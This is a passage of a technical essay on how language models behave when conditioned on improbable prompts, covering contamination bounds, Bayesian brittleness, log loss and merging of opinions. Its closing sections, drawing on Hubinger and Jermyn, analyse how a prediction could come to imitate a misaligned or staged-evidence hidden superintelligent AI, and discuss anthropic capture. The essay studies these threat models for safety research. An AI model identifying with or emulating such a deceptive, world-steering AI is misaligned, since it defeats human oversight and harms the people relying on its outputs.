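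The growth is slow compared with contamination. Each thousandfold drop in P(E) roughly doubles the odds in favour of B, but it would multiply by a thousand the odds of a contaminant that always produces E. Conditioning on readings above 6 raises the total variation distance between the model and the truth from 0.012 to about 0.35. This is a thirtyfold increase, whereas the ε/P(E) bound allows a billionfold one.

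A variant of contamination helps to explain the difference. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, compare the ordinary contamination class with a geometric one, which averages logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves:

$$Q \propto P^{1-\varepsilon}\, C^{\varepsilon}.$$

Conditioning a geometric mixture on E leaves ε unchanged, because restricting Q to E and rescaling it gives a geometric mixture of $P_E$ and $C_E$ with the same weights. The model's version of instrument B is a geometric mixture of the correct distribution, with weight 0.88, and a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, with weight 0.12. The weight of the wrong component stays at 0.12 however extreme the reading. Its influence grows only because the two components disagree more about more extreme readings.

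An error in the standard deviation is also fairly easy to find. At 0.0012 nats per reading, ten thousand readings provide more than 11 nats of evidence against the model. A fault that begins only beyond 5 would be much harder to find. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, by Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan, shows that the mean and standard deviation reveal little about extreme values. A normal distribution gives a value at least six standard deviations from the mean about two chances in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can give it one chance in 36, which is 14 million times as much. They call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", since even a moderate amount of data would expose such a distribution. A distribution that looks normal in the middle and has somewhat fatter tails is much harder to detect.

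### Sensitivity to the prior

Bayesian statisticians have studied the same problem with the prior in the role of P and the observed data in the role of E. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, add a vanishingly small amount of a contaminant C to the prior and measure how fast the posterior changes relative to the prior. In total variation distance, and in the notation used here, this local sensitivity is

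$$\frac{C(E)}{P(E)} \cdot \frac{d_{TV}(P_E, C_E)}{d_{TV}(P, C)}.$$

The first fraction is the gain in the contaminant's odds. The second compares how different the two distributions are after conditioning with how different they were before. The contaminant matters only if it predicts the data better than P does and leads to different conclusions from the data.

Gustafson and Wasserman then study how the worst sensitivity changes as data accumulate. They assume n independent observations, k unknown parameters, a smooth prior that excludes no parameter value, and the usual conditions under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution. If C can be any distribution, the worst sensitivity grows in proportion to $n^{k/2}$. With ten parameters, ten times as much data makes it 100,000 times as large. Their simplest example has one parameter with a standard normal prior, and the observations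 scatter around that parameter with standard deviation 1. The worst sensitivity is $\sqrt{n+1}$ when the average of the data equals the prior mean, and larger when the two differ.

Their first theorem is consistent with the bound on proportional errors, even though it gives the same growth rate for priors inside a density ratio class, however narrow the class is. In the proof, they raise the prior by a fixed factor in a small region around the parameter value that fits the data best, and then shrink the region. The changes in the prior and the posterior both go to zero, but the ratio of the posterior change to the prior change approaches the posterior density divided by the prior density, which is large. As with the five worlds that were 10% too probable, the amplification factor is huge, but the resulting error stays within the proportional limit. Local sensitivity is a rate, so it doesn't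 give the size of the final error.

Gustafson and Wasserman also found classes that behave better. When they allowed only normal priors, used geometric mixtures and measured change by a divergence of the same family as relative entropy, the sensitivity in the normal example fell in proportion to 1/n. Even then, surprising data made the inference more than twenty times as sensitive. With five observations, the sensitivity was 0.167 if their average matched the prior mean and 3.774 if it lay four prior standard deviations away. With 100 observations, the figures were 0.010 and 0.313. Gustafson and Wasserman acknowledge that a class that is too small may understate the sensitivity. Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, adds that the result depends heavily on how one measures the change to the prior, and that the class of changes has to become less rich as the number of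 parameters grows.

### The brittleness theorems

Contaminating the prior adds hypotheses or changes their weights. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan also allow small changes to what each hypothesis predicts about the data, and they prove a much more severe kind of instability.

Their first theorem assumes that the probability of an observation under every hypothesis approaches zero as the observation is specified more finely, as is normal for continuous measurements. However small the permitted change to the model in total variation distance, if the observations are precise enough, the posterior values from the changed models cover the whole range possible under the original prior. This holds for any quantity being estimated and any number of observations.

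A simple example of the mechanism is estimating the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from one observation at 1/2. In the first model, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 moves most of the probability towards one end of the interval or the other. The second model differs only in a narrow gap around 1/2, where it multiplies the density by one billionth unless θ is at least 0.999. Before the observation, both models give an expected mean of about 1/2. Afterwards the first still gives 1/2, but the second gives a value close to 1, because the observation would have been very unlikely unless θ was at least 0.999. Narrowing the gap makes the two models as similar as we like, and their estimates still differ this much if the observation is precise enough to fall inside the gap.

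With this error, the model gives the observation almost no probability under most hypotheses and the correct probability under a few. Q/P therefore varies by a factor of a billion within E, which a limit on proportional error would rule out.

The second theorem concerns incomplete knowledge. Suppose a statistician specifies the prior only through finitely many features, such as the first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to the kth power). Under weak conditions, the priors that agree with this specification again yield posterior values across the whole possible range. In one example, the prior value of the mean is 1/2, and after a single observation with precision δ the highest posterior value is at least

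$$1 - 4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}.$$

The formula guarantees 0.99 with one moment and an observation accurate to nine decimal places, but with five moments it requires accuracy to about 34 decimal places. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of very precise data, and Owhadi and his co-authors note that at a fixed precision it seems to disappear once there are enough moments.

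They also report that inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Suppose a bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands heads, while the others land tails 51% of the time. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 92.5%. An analyst who thinks there are 100 coins, and that the others are perfectly fair, would get 91.2%. Language models also have finitely many tokens, but that doesn't guarantee robustness. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* extends the problem to discretised versions of continuous systems, where there are finitely many outcomes but each is very improbable. A particular long prompt is also one of finitely many outcomes, and it can be as improbable as a measurement with many decimal places.

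*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* argues that the result depends on how a small change is defined. The theorem compares what each hypothesis predicts over all possible data, so a large error at the data actually observed adds little to the measured difference if those data had low probability. The paper proposes a stricter measure, under which two models are close only if they give every possible observation nearly the same probability, averaged over the hypotheses. The posterior error is then at most this distance divided by the probability of the observation, which removes the brittleness but keeps the familiar amplification factor.

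The reply is correct, and it shows that the two sets of theorems do not contradict each other. It is less reassuring about language models, because their training loss is an average over all texts and so resembles the measure under which inference is brittle. To use the stricter measure, a developer would have to know the model's error at each possible prompt, and developers lack that information for rare prompts.

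Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan anticipate part of this debate by pointing out that closeness in relative entropy would guarantee a weaker property, namely that the posteriors from randomly drawn data are similarly distributed under both priors. But they also cite Gustafson and Wasserman's result that sensitivity for given data keeps growing even under relative entropy. In their view, learning requires some instability. They consider hypotheses whose probabilities for the data all lie within a factor α of a common reference value. If α = 1, the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, so nothing can be learned from them. In an example where the highest prior value is 50%, α = 2 allows a posterior value of 80%, and α = 10 allows 99%. The odds can change by a factor of α², the same limit as for proportional errors, with α in place of $e^{\eta}$. If a tolerance factor γ instead applies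 to each of n observations, the odds can change by a factor of $\gamma^{2n}$. A tolerance of 1% per observation then allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 400 million after a thousand observations.

### What log loss constrains

Training by log loss penalizes holes much more than contamination. If a model gives a total probability of one billionth to half of the texts that P produces, its excess loss is about 9.7 nats, and it would be infinite if that probability were zero. If half of the model's output is instead rubbish that P never produces, the excess loss is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Mixing in 99% noise, as Theis and colleagues do, raises the loss by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image, while models of the small images they discuss can differ by thousands of nats.

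A model that cannot match P exactly therefore does best to spread its probability too widely. Theis and colleagues show this by fitting a single normal distribution to data that form several clusters. Minimising relative entropy produces a broad distribution that covers all the clusters and puts a lot of probability on the empty space between them. Two other training objectives produce a narrow distribution that fits only one cluster.

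Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put a number on the protection against holes. They look at the texts to which the model gives less than 1/N of the true probability. Texts from P fall into this group with a probability of at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

If a model's excess loss is 0.01 nats, it underestimates the probability of at most one text in a thousand by a factor of 60,000 or more. Relative entropy is only the average of ln(P/Q), and Chen and colleagues argue that the whole distribution of ln(P/Q) is more informative. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, relative entropy rose in proportion to sequence length, but the share of badly underestimated sequences did not. That share sometimes rose during training even as relative entropy fell.

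The protection is an average over P, so it guarantees little under a rare condition. If P(E) is 0.00001, one text in a thousand is a hundred times the probability of E, so the model could badly underestimate every text in E. Reducing half of E to a billionth of its proper probability adds about ten times P(E), or 0.0001 nats, to the log loss. A contaminant that makes up half of the conditional distribution adds at most about P(E), or 0.00001 nats. Log loss still penalises the underestimate ten times as much, but both amounts are tiny.

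Finite data can also create holes directly. Chen and colleagues consider a model that sets an event's probability to its frequency in the sample, so a rare event that never occurred gets a probability of zero. Smoothing removes the hole by adding a contaminant, which makes the infinite loss finite. The contaminant also determines the model's predictions when the model is conditioned on that event.

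Replacing log loss with another standard score would not solve the problem. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper scoring rule reliably separates distributions with different tails. Under log loss, for example, mixing in a heavy-tailed distribution with weight ε raises the expected loss by at most about ε nats, yet far enough into the tail that distribution supplies nearly all of the model's probability, however small ε is. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result but mentions a possible way around it, which is to apply several scoring rules, since a forecast that scores almost perfectly under one may do worse under another. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)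 gives the same warning about tails for recent models that predict from tables of data.

The loss thus does little to determine the shape of the error under a rare condition, which depends instead on the model's design. A model that can represent only normal distributions learns its standard deviation from common readings, and this also fixes its tail. The tail will be accurate if the true distribution is normal and could be wrong by a factor of millions if it is not. An n-gram model with uniform smoothing produces random words under a rare condition. A large neural network extrapolates from the patterns it found in common texts, and a low training loss is no evidence that those patterns hold in rare ones.

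## Why long ordinary prompts usually work

The bounds based on 1/P(E) seem to imply that long prompts should make models unreliable, yet people paste whole contracts into chat assistants and get sensible answers. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates that even a perfect model would lose about 0.32 nats per byte on recent web text. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1,270 nats for a thousand tokens, so a typical text of that length has a probability of about one in $10^{550}$. Using it as a prompt would give an amplification factor of $10^{550}$, and no trained model is accurate enough for the bound to guarantee anything after that.

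The bounds are correct, but they describe the worst case for a single prompt, in which nearly all of the model's error lies in that prompt's continuations. This can be true of only a few of the many possible long prompts.

### The average over prompts

Let x be the first n tokens of a text. The chain rule for relative entropy, which earlier split the excess loss between texts inside and outside one condition, can also split it among all possible values of x:

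$$\kappa = D(P_n \| Q_n) + \sum_x P(x)\, D(P_x \| Q_x).$$

Here $P_n$ and $Q_n$ are the distributions of the first n tokens, and $P_x$ and $Q_x$ are the conditional distributions of what follows x. The first term is never negative, so the conditional error, averaged over prompts drawn from P, is at most κ. This average multiplies the error after each prompt by the tiny probability P(x) instead of dividing by it, so a large error after one prompt counts only in proportion to how often that prompt occurs.

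In the weather bulletins, the conditional error after "snow" is 0.037 nats, a hundred times κ. But only one bulletin in a hundred begins with "snow", and the error after "dry" is zero, so the average over bulletins is again κ.

κ can be large for long texts, so the error on the next token is a more useful measure. If we apply the split after every token, the average next-token errors add up to κ. If κ is 10 nats for texts of a thousand tokens, as in an earlier example, the average next-token error is 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance for the next token is then at most about seven percentage points.

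Markov's inequality limits how often prompts can have a much larger error than average. The conditional error is never negative and averages at most κ, so prompts with an error above k have a total probability of at most κ/k. In the same example, the next-token error can exceed 0.5 nats at no more than 2% of positions.

Total variation distance behaves almost as well. If we draw a prompt from P and let the model continue it, the resulting distribution of texts differs from Q only in how the prompt is chosen, so it is within ε of Q. Since Q is within ε of P, the new distribution is within 2ε of P, and that distance is exactly the average conditional error. The average can exceed ε, but at most by a factor of two, which is far less than $10^{550}$. In a five-outcome example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, two distributions start 0.200 apart, and their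 average distance after one observation is 0.233.

A low training loss is therefore evidence that a model does well after typical prompts. Developers cannot measure the excess part of that loss directly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits a curve to measured losses to estimate the part that no model could avoid, and treats the rest as an approximation of the relative entropy.

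A model can have a low average loss and still predict rare tokens badly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small models that differed only in the random seed used for training. After training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens. On infrequent tokens they disagreed more than they had before training, when they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. Conflicting predictions can't all be right, so some of the models must have been wrong about rare tokens, even though every model's loss fell steadily.

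### Merging opinions

Longer prompts even improve the predictions if we also assume that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Then, with probability one under P, the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions of the entire future tends to zero as the observed past grows. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this in 1962, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem in the form used here.

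The proof uses the ratio P(x)/Q(x) as the text x gets longer. Under the assumption, this ratio settles at a finite positive value. For a continuation y, the ratio of the conditional probabilities, P(y|x)/Q(y|x), is P(xy)/Q(xy) divided by P(x)/Q(x). Once P(x)/Q(x) has settled, likely continuations hardly change it, so P and Q give those continuations nearly the same conditional probabilities.

A language model can satisfy absolute continuity for texts of limited length by giving every token some probability. For endless texts the assumption is much stronger. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each rules out the long-run share of heads that the other expects. As QuantEcon explains, the distance between their forecasts stays at 1 for the whole future and at 0.45 for the next toss. A language model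 with a small, permanent error at every token is in a similar position. Its forecast of an endless future never merges with the truth, but its next-token error doesn't have to grow. A weaker assumption would not be enough for the theorem, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary.

Forecasts can also be slow to merge. QuantEcon simulated two observers watching 80 sequences of coin tosses, one who expected mostly tails and one who expected mostly heads. The average distance between their forecasts was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the observer who expected heads had given such coins almost no probability.

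Measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that real models are closer to the case where next-token error stays steady. They compared three pairs of similar-sized models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, predicting the same tokens with increasing amounts of preceding text. The disagreement within pairs fell sharply over the first few tokens of context and then changed little, up to 32,768 tokens. At the loss rate given above, a context of that length has a probability of around $10^{-18{,}000}$. If improbable contexts were enough to ruin the predictions, the disagreement would have grown unless both models in a pair went wrong in the same way. The models may share some errors, which this comparison can't detect, but it would be strange if shared errors accounted for all the damage.

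### Prompts that someone chooses

The average bound and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem both apply to prompts drawn from P, but users do not draw their prompts from P. They write what they need, and some look for prompts that make the model fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives its error rates for prompts drawn from the same fixed distribution as the training data, and acknowledges that the rates may be even higher otherwise. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) calls the assumption that training and test data share a distribution unrealistic for language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a change of distribution as a reason to study rare outputs, because it can make the worst behaviour much more likely.

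The guarantee weakens gradually as the choice of prompts departs from P. Suppose a user's prompts come from a distribution R that makes no prompt more than c times as probable as P does. Then

$$\sum_x R(x)\, D(P_x\|Q_x) \;\le\; c \sum_x P(x)\, D(P_x\|Q_x) \;\le\; c\,\kappa.$$

If R equals P, c is 1 and this is the average bound. If the user always submits one particular prompt, c is 1 divided by that prompt's probability, and this is the worst-case bound. Many uses fall between these extremes. If someone draws prompts at random from a certain kind F, such as customer complaints, c is 1/P(F). If one text in a thousand is a complaint, the average error after a complaint is at most 1,000κ, however long and distinctive the complaints are.

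A chosen prompt can be a poor representative of its kind, and this shows up in a different number from its probability. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, study an idealised predictor that averages over all computable sources of data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its total expected error over an endless sequence is finite, but they point out that it can predict the future very badly after a past that is not typical of the true source. They measure this with the randomness deficiency,

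$$d(x) = \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which is the number of bits by which the predictor's log loss on x falls below that of the true source. A past drawn from P has a deficiency above d bits with probability at most $2^{-d}$, whatever its length.

The deficiency d(x) limits the predictor's error on what follows x. The predictor's extra loss on a continuation y is d(x) − d(xy). Because the predictor gives every text at least a fixed fraction w of its true probability, d(xy) cannot fall below $\log_2 w$, so the extra loss is at most $d(x) + \log_2(1/w)$ bits. Chernov and colleagues prove a stronger result that replaces d(x) with the number of bits needed to describe d(x). Both bounds depend on the true probability of x only through its ratio to the probability the predictor gave x.

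A model of a fair coin might be correct except that it gives a one-in-a-million probability to the coin having two heads. Every sequence of a thousand tosses has the same true probability, about $10^{-301}$. A jumbled sequence contains tails, which rule out a two-headed coin, so the model correctly gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After a thousand heads, the model gives another head a probability of almost 100%, although the true probability is still 50%. The deficiency is almost zero for the jumbled sequence and 980 bits for the thousand heads.

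### Details that cancel

Most of the improbability of a long prompt comes from details that have no bearing on the continuation. To see what happens to them, compare two explanations of a prompt, $H_1$ and $H_2$. After conditioning, their odds are

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

A detail that is equally likely under both explanations multiplies the top and bottom of the last fraction by the same number, so it doesn't change the fraction's value.

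After the bulletin "snow, heavy", the odds of real snow against a clerk's slip were 4 to 1. Suppose each bulletin also carries a random eight-digit number. P(E) falls by a factor of 100 million, to $10^{-11}$, but the odds stay at 4 to 1. A model that gives the number a hundred times its proper probability also gets 4 to 1, if it makes the same mistake under both explanations. But suppose clerks mostly make slips on forms whose numbers end in 7, so that this ending is ten times as likely after a slip as after real snow. The odds for a bulletin with that ending are then 4 to 10, because the last digit is evidence of a slip, even though the whole number is just as improbable as before.

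QuantEcon's two observers show the same cancellation on a larger scale. In one simulated sequence of 600 tosses, about 64% were heads. Both observers gave the exact sequence a probability below $10^{-170}$, but their probabilities differed by a factor of only 59. Nearly all of the improbability comes from the order of the tosses. Neither observer thinks the order depends on the coin, so it cancels, and only the number of heads affects what they infer.

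In a trained model, the cancellation is unlikely to be exact, and small errors can compound, as they did with a 1% tolerance per observation. Over a thousand irrelevant details, errors of 1% in the likelihood ratio change the odds by a factor of about 21,000 if they all favour the same explanation, but typically by a factor of only about 1.4 if their directions are random. Long prompts are therefore safe only if the model's small errors about irrelevant details don't systematically favour one explanation. Training discourages such a bias somewhat when it affects common texts, because the resulting wrong predictions increase the loss.

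### Texts the model has never seen

Training adjusts a model's next-token probabilities directly, so a user doesn't have to obtain them by dividing one tiny, slightly wrong whole-text probability by another, as the objection assumes. If a model overestimates the probability of each token in a particular thousand-token text by 1%, it overestimates the probability of the whole text by a factor of about 21,000, but its prediction at any one position is still within 1%. The accumulated factor is the same for every continuation of the text, so it cancels when the model conditions on that text.

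This would not help if the model had to learn each context separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible contexts of two tokens and about $10^{47}$ of ten. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) notes that the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length, which makes it impossible to estimate the probabilities by counting. A neural network uses the same parameters in every context, so what it learns from one text changes its predictions for others.

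Cagnetta and colleagues propose that a model can start to use the token n places back once there are enough training data for the strongest correlation at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. The correlation comes from the whole corpus, so no particular context has to occur twice. With more data, the model can use tokens from further back. Their theory assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach well, which they expect not to hold for n-gram models and shallow networks. But the theory closely predicted how the loss of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models fell with more data, both on a collection of short stories and on Wikipedia articles, which suggests that deep networks learn this way.

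Sharing parameters makes accuracy on unseen texts possible, but does not guarantee it. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. When they gave it openings that never occur in such strings, such as "abaa", it still made the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time. They also trained two other models with extra examples, which were helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. Since the loss did not determine what the models did after an impossible opening, the first model's partial success must have come from the tendencies of the network and the training procedure.

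Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for prompts that are merely very improbable. Prompts often list several solved examples of a task and then pose a new case. In a simplified setting where the true distribution completes such prompts correctly, the researchers construct another distribution that gets the new case wrong but differs from the true one only on a few texts containing the prompt. A longer list of examples makes the prompt less probable, so the relative entropy between the two distributions can be made arbitrarily small, and the difference can't be detected from the training loss. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, but low relative entropy alone does not explain why.

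### What "unlikely" has to mean

Suppose that some description T of a prompt, such as "a request to move a meeting", includes everything in it that affects the continuation, under both P and Q. Conditioning on the full prompt then gives the same distribution as conditioning on T, and the worst-case bounds hold with P(T) in place of P(E):

$$d_{TV}(P_E, Q_E) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{P(T)}, \qquad D(P_E\|Q_E) \le \frac{\kappa}{P(T)}.$$

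The broadest such description gives the best bound because it has the highest probability. A condition's low probability matters only when even this description has a probability that is small compared with the model's error. A rare string is therefore a problem only if it indicates a rare kind of situation. In the coin example, the description of the jumbled sequence is "a tail has come up", which has a probability of almost 1, and the description of the thousand heads is "no tail has come up", which has a probability of $10^{-301}$.

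Real prompts satisfy this condition only approximately. Continuations repeat names and numbers from the prompt, so comparisons between them must allow for these substitutions. A more serious problem is that T must include everything that affects the model, and a model's output may depend on details that are irrelevant under P. Under this definition, a user also cannot detect an unlikely condition from the log loss on the prompt, because most of that loss may come from details that cancel.

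Consistent with this definition, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models barely changed as the context grew by thousands of tokens, but was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text.

An invoice with a random twelve-digit serial number is a trillion times less probable than the same invoice without a specified number, but it is the same kind of document, so nothing else about the continuation should change. The number 000000000000 is just as probable under random numbering, but a test record would explain it better. Suppose one invoice in a million is a test record, and one test record in a hundred has this number. The odds are then about 10,000 to 1 that the invoice is a test record, so the prompt does describe a rare kind of situation. A serial number can also disturb the model's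 output directly if it contains a "glitch token", which was so rare in training that the model never learned to handle it properly. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that language models are sensitive to these tokens.

A new email asking a colleague to move Thursday's meeting because of a dentist's appointment may be a sequence of words that nobody has written before. The exact string is astronomically improbable, but requests to move a meeting are common. If they make up one text in ten thousand, a corpus of ten billion texts contains a million of them, and a systematic fault in how the model answers them would raise the training loss noticeably. Treating the email as one of these requests, rather than as an exact string, reduces the factor in the bound from $10^{50}$ or more to ten thousand. The bound is still too weak to guarantee a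 good reply, but there is reason to expect one because the model was trained on many similar messages and generalises from them.

A news report of an event that never happened can still be an ordinary prompt. If a report describes a town council approving a bus route that does not exist, the model has seen thousands of similar reports, so it makes little difference that this one is false. A report of the research ban in Jermyn's "Patient Research" prompt is different, even if it is only a headline, because no real reports of such a ban exist. The continuation then depends on the relative probabilities the model assigns to several unlikely explanations, including a real ban, a novel and a hoax. Extra paragraphs of ordinary newspaper prose would make the prompt far less probable, but they would change those relative probabilities only if they fit one explanation better than another.

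## When a rare explanation takes over the conditional distribution

Suppose a prompt reports that researchers have solved the alignment problem and that independent experts have confirmed the solution. Like the report of a research ban, this report has only unlikely explanations. The explanation the user wants is that the report is true, which has a probability of one in a million. Another is that it is an elaborate hoax, which has a probability of one in 10 million. Either would be certain to produce this text. If nothing else could have produced it, conditioning on the text leaves odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the report being true, so the hoax has a probability of about 9%.

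Suppose a model assigns the hoax a probability of one in 100,000. This error adds less than 0.00001 nats to the training loss, but after conditioning, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the hoax, a probability of about 91%. The hoax behaves like a contaminant that always produces the condition. It is a competing explanation, or rival, meaning another way the condition could have come about.

### Accurate and inaccurate takeover

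A rival explanation can also take over when the model has made no error. If such hoaxes really do have a probability of one in 100,000, then 91% is correct.

| True probability of hoax | Model's probability of hoax | Correct share after conditioning | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 91% |
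| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 91% | 9% |

A user who sees only the output cannot tell an inaccurate takeover (second row) from an accurate one (third row). A better model would fix only the inaccurate one, and if the takeover is accurate, the user has to change the condition. In the last row the model's error is large but helps the user, who wanted to read the solution and usually gets a text from the world that contains it.

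Cases where a rare explanation takes over and the model is right can become more common as the world changes. Hubinger and colleagues compare conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 the most likely players were exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. If AI systems come to write the best alignment research, a model conditioned on excellent research will correctly predict what those systems write, and some of those systems may be misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless someone finds a way around this, predicting the future is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway.

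It is unclear what an accurate probability would be for some rival explanations. Hoaxes and novels are common enough to have frequencies, but a hidden superintelligent AI either exists or doesn't, and the training data may not settle which. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the unknown process that generated the data from the probabilities someone with a given prior should hold after seeing the data. Only those probabilities can serve as a standard for a hidden AI, and they depend on the prior. Two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of 100, enough to change the probability in the example from 9% to 91%.

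### Fiction, prompts, simulations and hidden AIs

Fiction is the most ordinary rival explanation. Hubinger and colleagues note that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit both a serious document and an April Fools' Day post. They expect further observations to distinguish the two. For example, the user could require that the document did not appear on 1 April, that it was still online on later days, and that alignment researchers had cryptographically signed statements calling the solution valid.

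Sincere mistakes are harder to exclude than fiction. A reader of Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* noted that a company might announce that it has solved alignment either because it has or because it has made an error that nobody noticed. Jermyn fully agreed. Signed endorsements from experts help less in this case, because experts who missed the error would also be sincere.

A model may also treat an improbable text as a prompt that somebody wrote to extract a prediction, instead of as a record of events. It might then extend the prompt with whatever that person would have written next. Jermyn's "Patient Research" prompt now has a competing explanation of this kind, since its exact words appear in a blog post about prompting. A model trained on that post could reasonably continue with the post's next heading instead of a textbook.

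Hubinger and colleagues see two responses to this problem. The first is to make prompts indistinguishable from real observations. They doubt this can work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone can verify the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, so a document from the future might contain factors that nobody today could supply. The second is to train a model that recognises a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the text were genuine. They are unsure how to guarantee this, but note that developers have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because a model that only extends its prompts is of little use.

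If a video contains subtle violations of physics, an animated film is a good explanation. More generally, a model might treat all its data as the product of a simulation, whose operators can make anything happen next. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. A lucky result from a random number generator could raise the probability of a simulation, because a simulation might contain such a convenient event. No further observation would rule out a simulation, because a simulation could contain that observation too. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that attributes its data to one specific physical process of collection, but they do not think that conditioning or ordinary training can guarantee this.

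The rival explanation that worries them most is that a malign superintelligent AI already exists and has staged the evidence. The model doesn't need an example of such an AI in its training data, only the ability to represent the possibility. Text that people were unlikely to produce on their own makes that possibility more probable. They admit this may seem far-fetched, but a complete solution to alignment within a year through normal research is also very improbable, and conditioning compares only the relative probabilities of explanations that fit the evidence.

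Adding detail to a prompt affects these rival explanations very differently. Suppose a report of a solution could be explained by a real solution, a work of fiction or a hidden AI, each of which would certainly produce the report. The user then adds that a list of named experts endorsed the solution within a month. Suppose such an endorsement would follow one real solution in 100 and appear in one work of fiction in a million, while a hidden AI could always arrange it.

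| Explanation | Weight, report only | Share | Weight with endorsements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 0.000001 | 1% | 0.00000001 | 9% |
| Fiction | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.0000000001 | 0.1% |
| Hidden AI | 0.0000001 | 0.1% | 0.0000001 | 91% |

The endorsements practically eliminate fiction, as intended. They also make the real solution 100 times less probable, but they don't make the hidden AI any less probable. A user who tests the longer prompt and finds that the output no longer reads like a story might think the problem is solved.

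### The floor on safe conditions

The table illustrates a general limit that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A user can condition on observations but not on the absence of a hidden AI. If such an AI can fake any observation, each requirement the user adds lowers the weight of natural explanations but not the weight of the AI explanation. Once the probability that a condition arises naturally drops below the probability that the AI already exists, the output is more likely to be the model's prediction of what the AI would write than of what people would write. The probability that the model assigns to being in a simulation sets a similar limit.

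Splitting a request into stages does not avoid the floor if each answer goes into the next prompt. In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn considers asking for alignment research from five years ahead, then conditioning on that research existing today and asking for another five years. He rejects the idea because five years of research appearing at once almost guarantees that a powerful AI was involved. Hubinger and colleagues add that the improbability stops compounding once the model correctly attributes the research to a predictive model like itself, but the most likely such model might not be aligned.

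Trying to exclude AI from the predicted world can also make AI a likely part of it. Jermyn wanted to keep a model from predicting people who consult that same model, because such predictions could become self-fulfilling. One could condition on a future in which researchers never use generative models. But researchers are so unlikely to abstain on their own that a deceptive AI steering the world becomes a likely explanation.

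The floor depends on the model's probabilities rather than the user's. Hubinger and colleagues discuss conditioning on a nuclear war that sets back computing but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. Suppose a user gives such a war one chance in 100 and a hidden AI one in a million. The condition then seems safe, because the war is 10,000 times as likely as the AI. But if the model has learned enough about international politics to give the war, perhaps correctly, one chance in 100 million, and also gives the AI one in a million, reports of the war will make the AI about 99% likely.

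If the condition is a future event, a user could first ask the model how likely it is. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder when the condition describes an altered present. The user would also need to know the probability the model gives to a hidden AI, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether one can test this safely.

The floor may be less restrictive than it looks. The natural probability of a condition includes every natural route to it, so a user who imagines only one route will underestimate that probability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a model conditioned on extraordinarily good research might infer that alignment research in that world was further along, even though the prompt did not say so. Such background changes would limit how improbable the scenario could become, and thus how strange the predictions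 could get.

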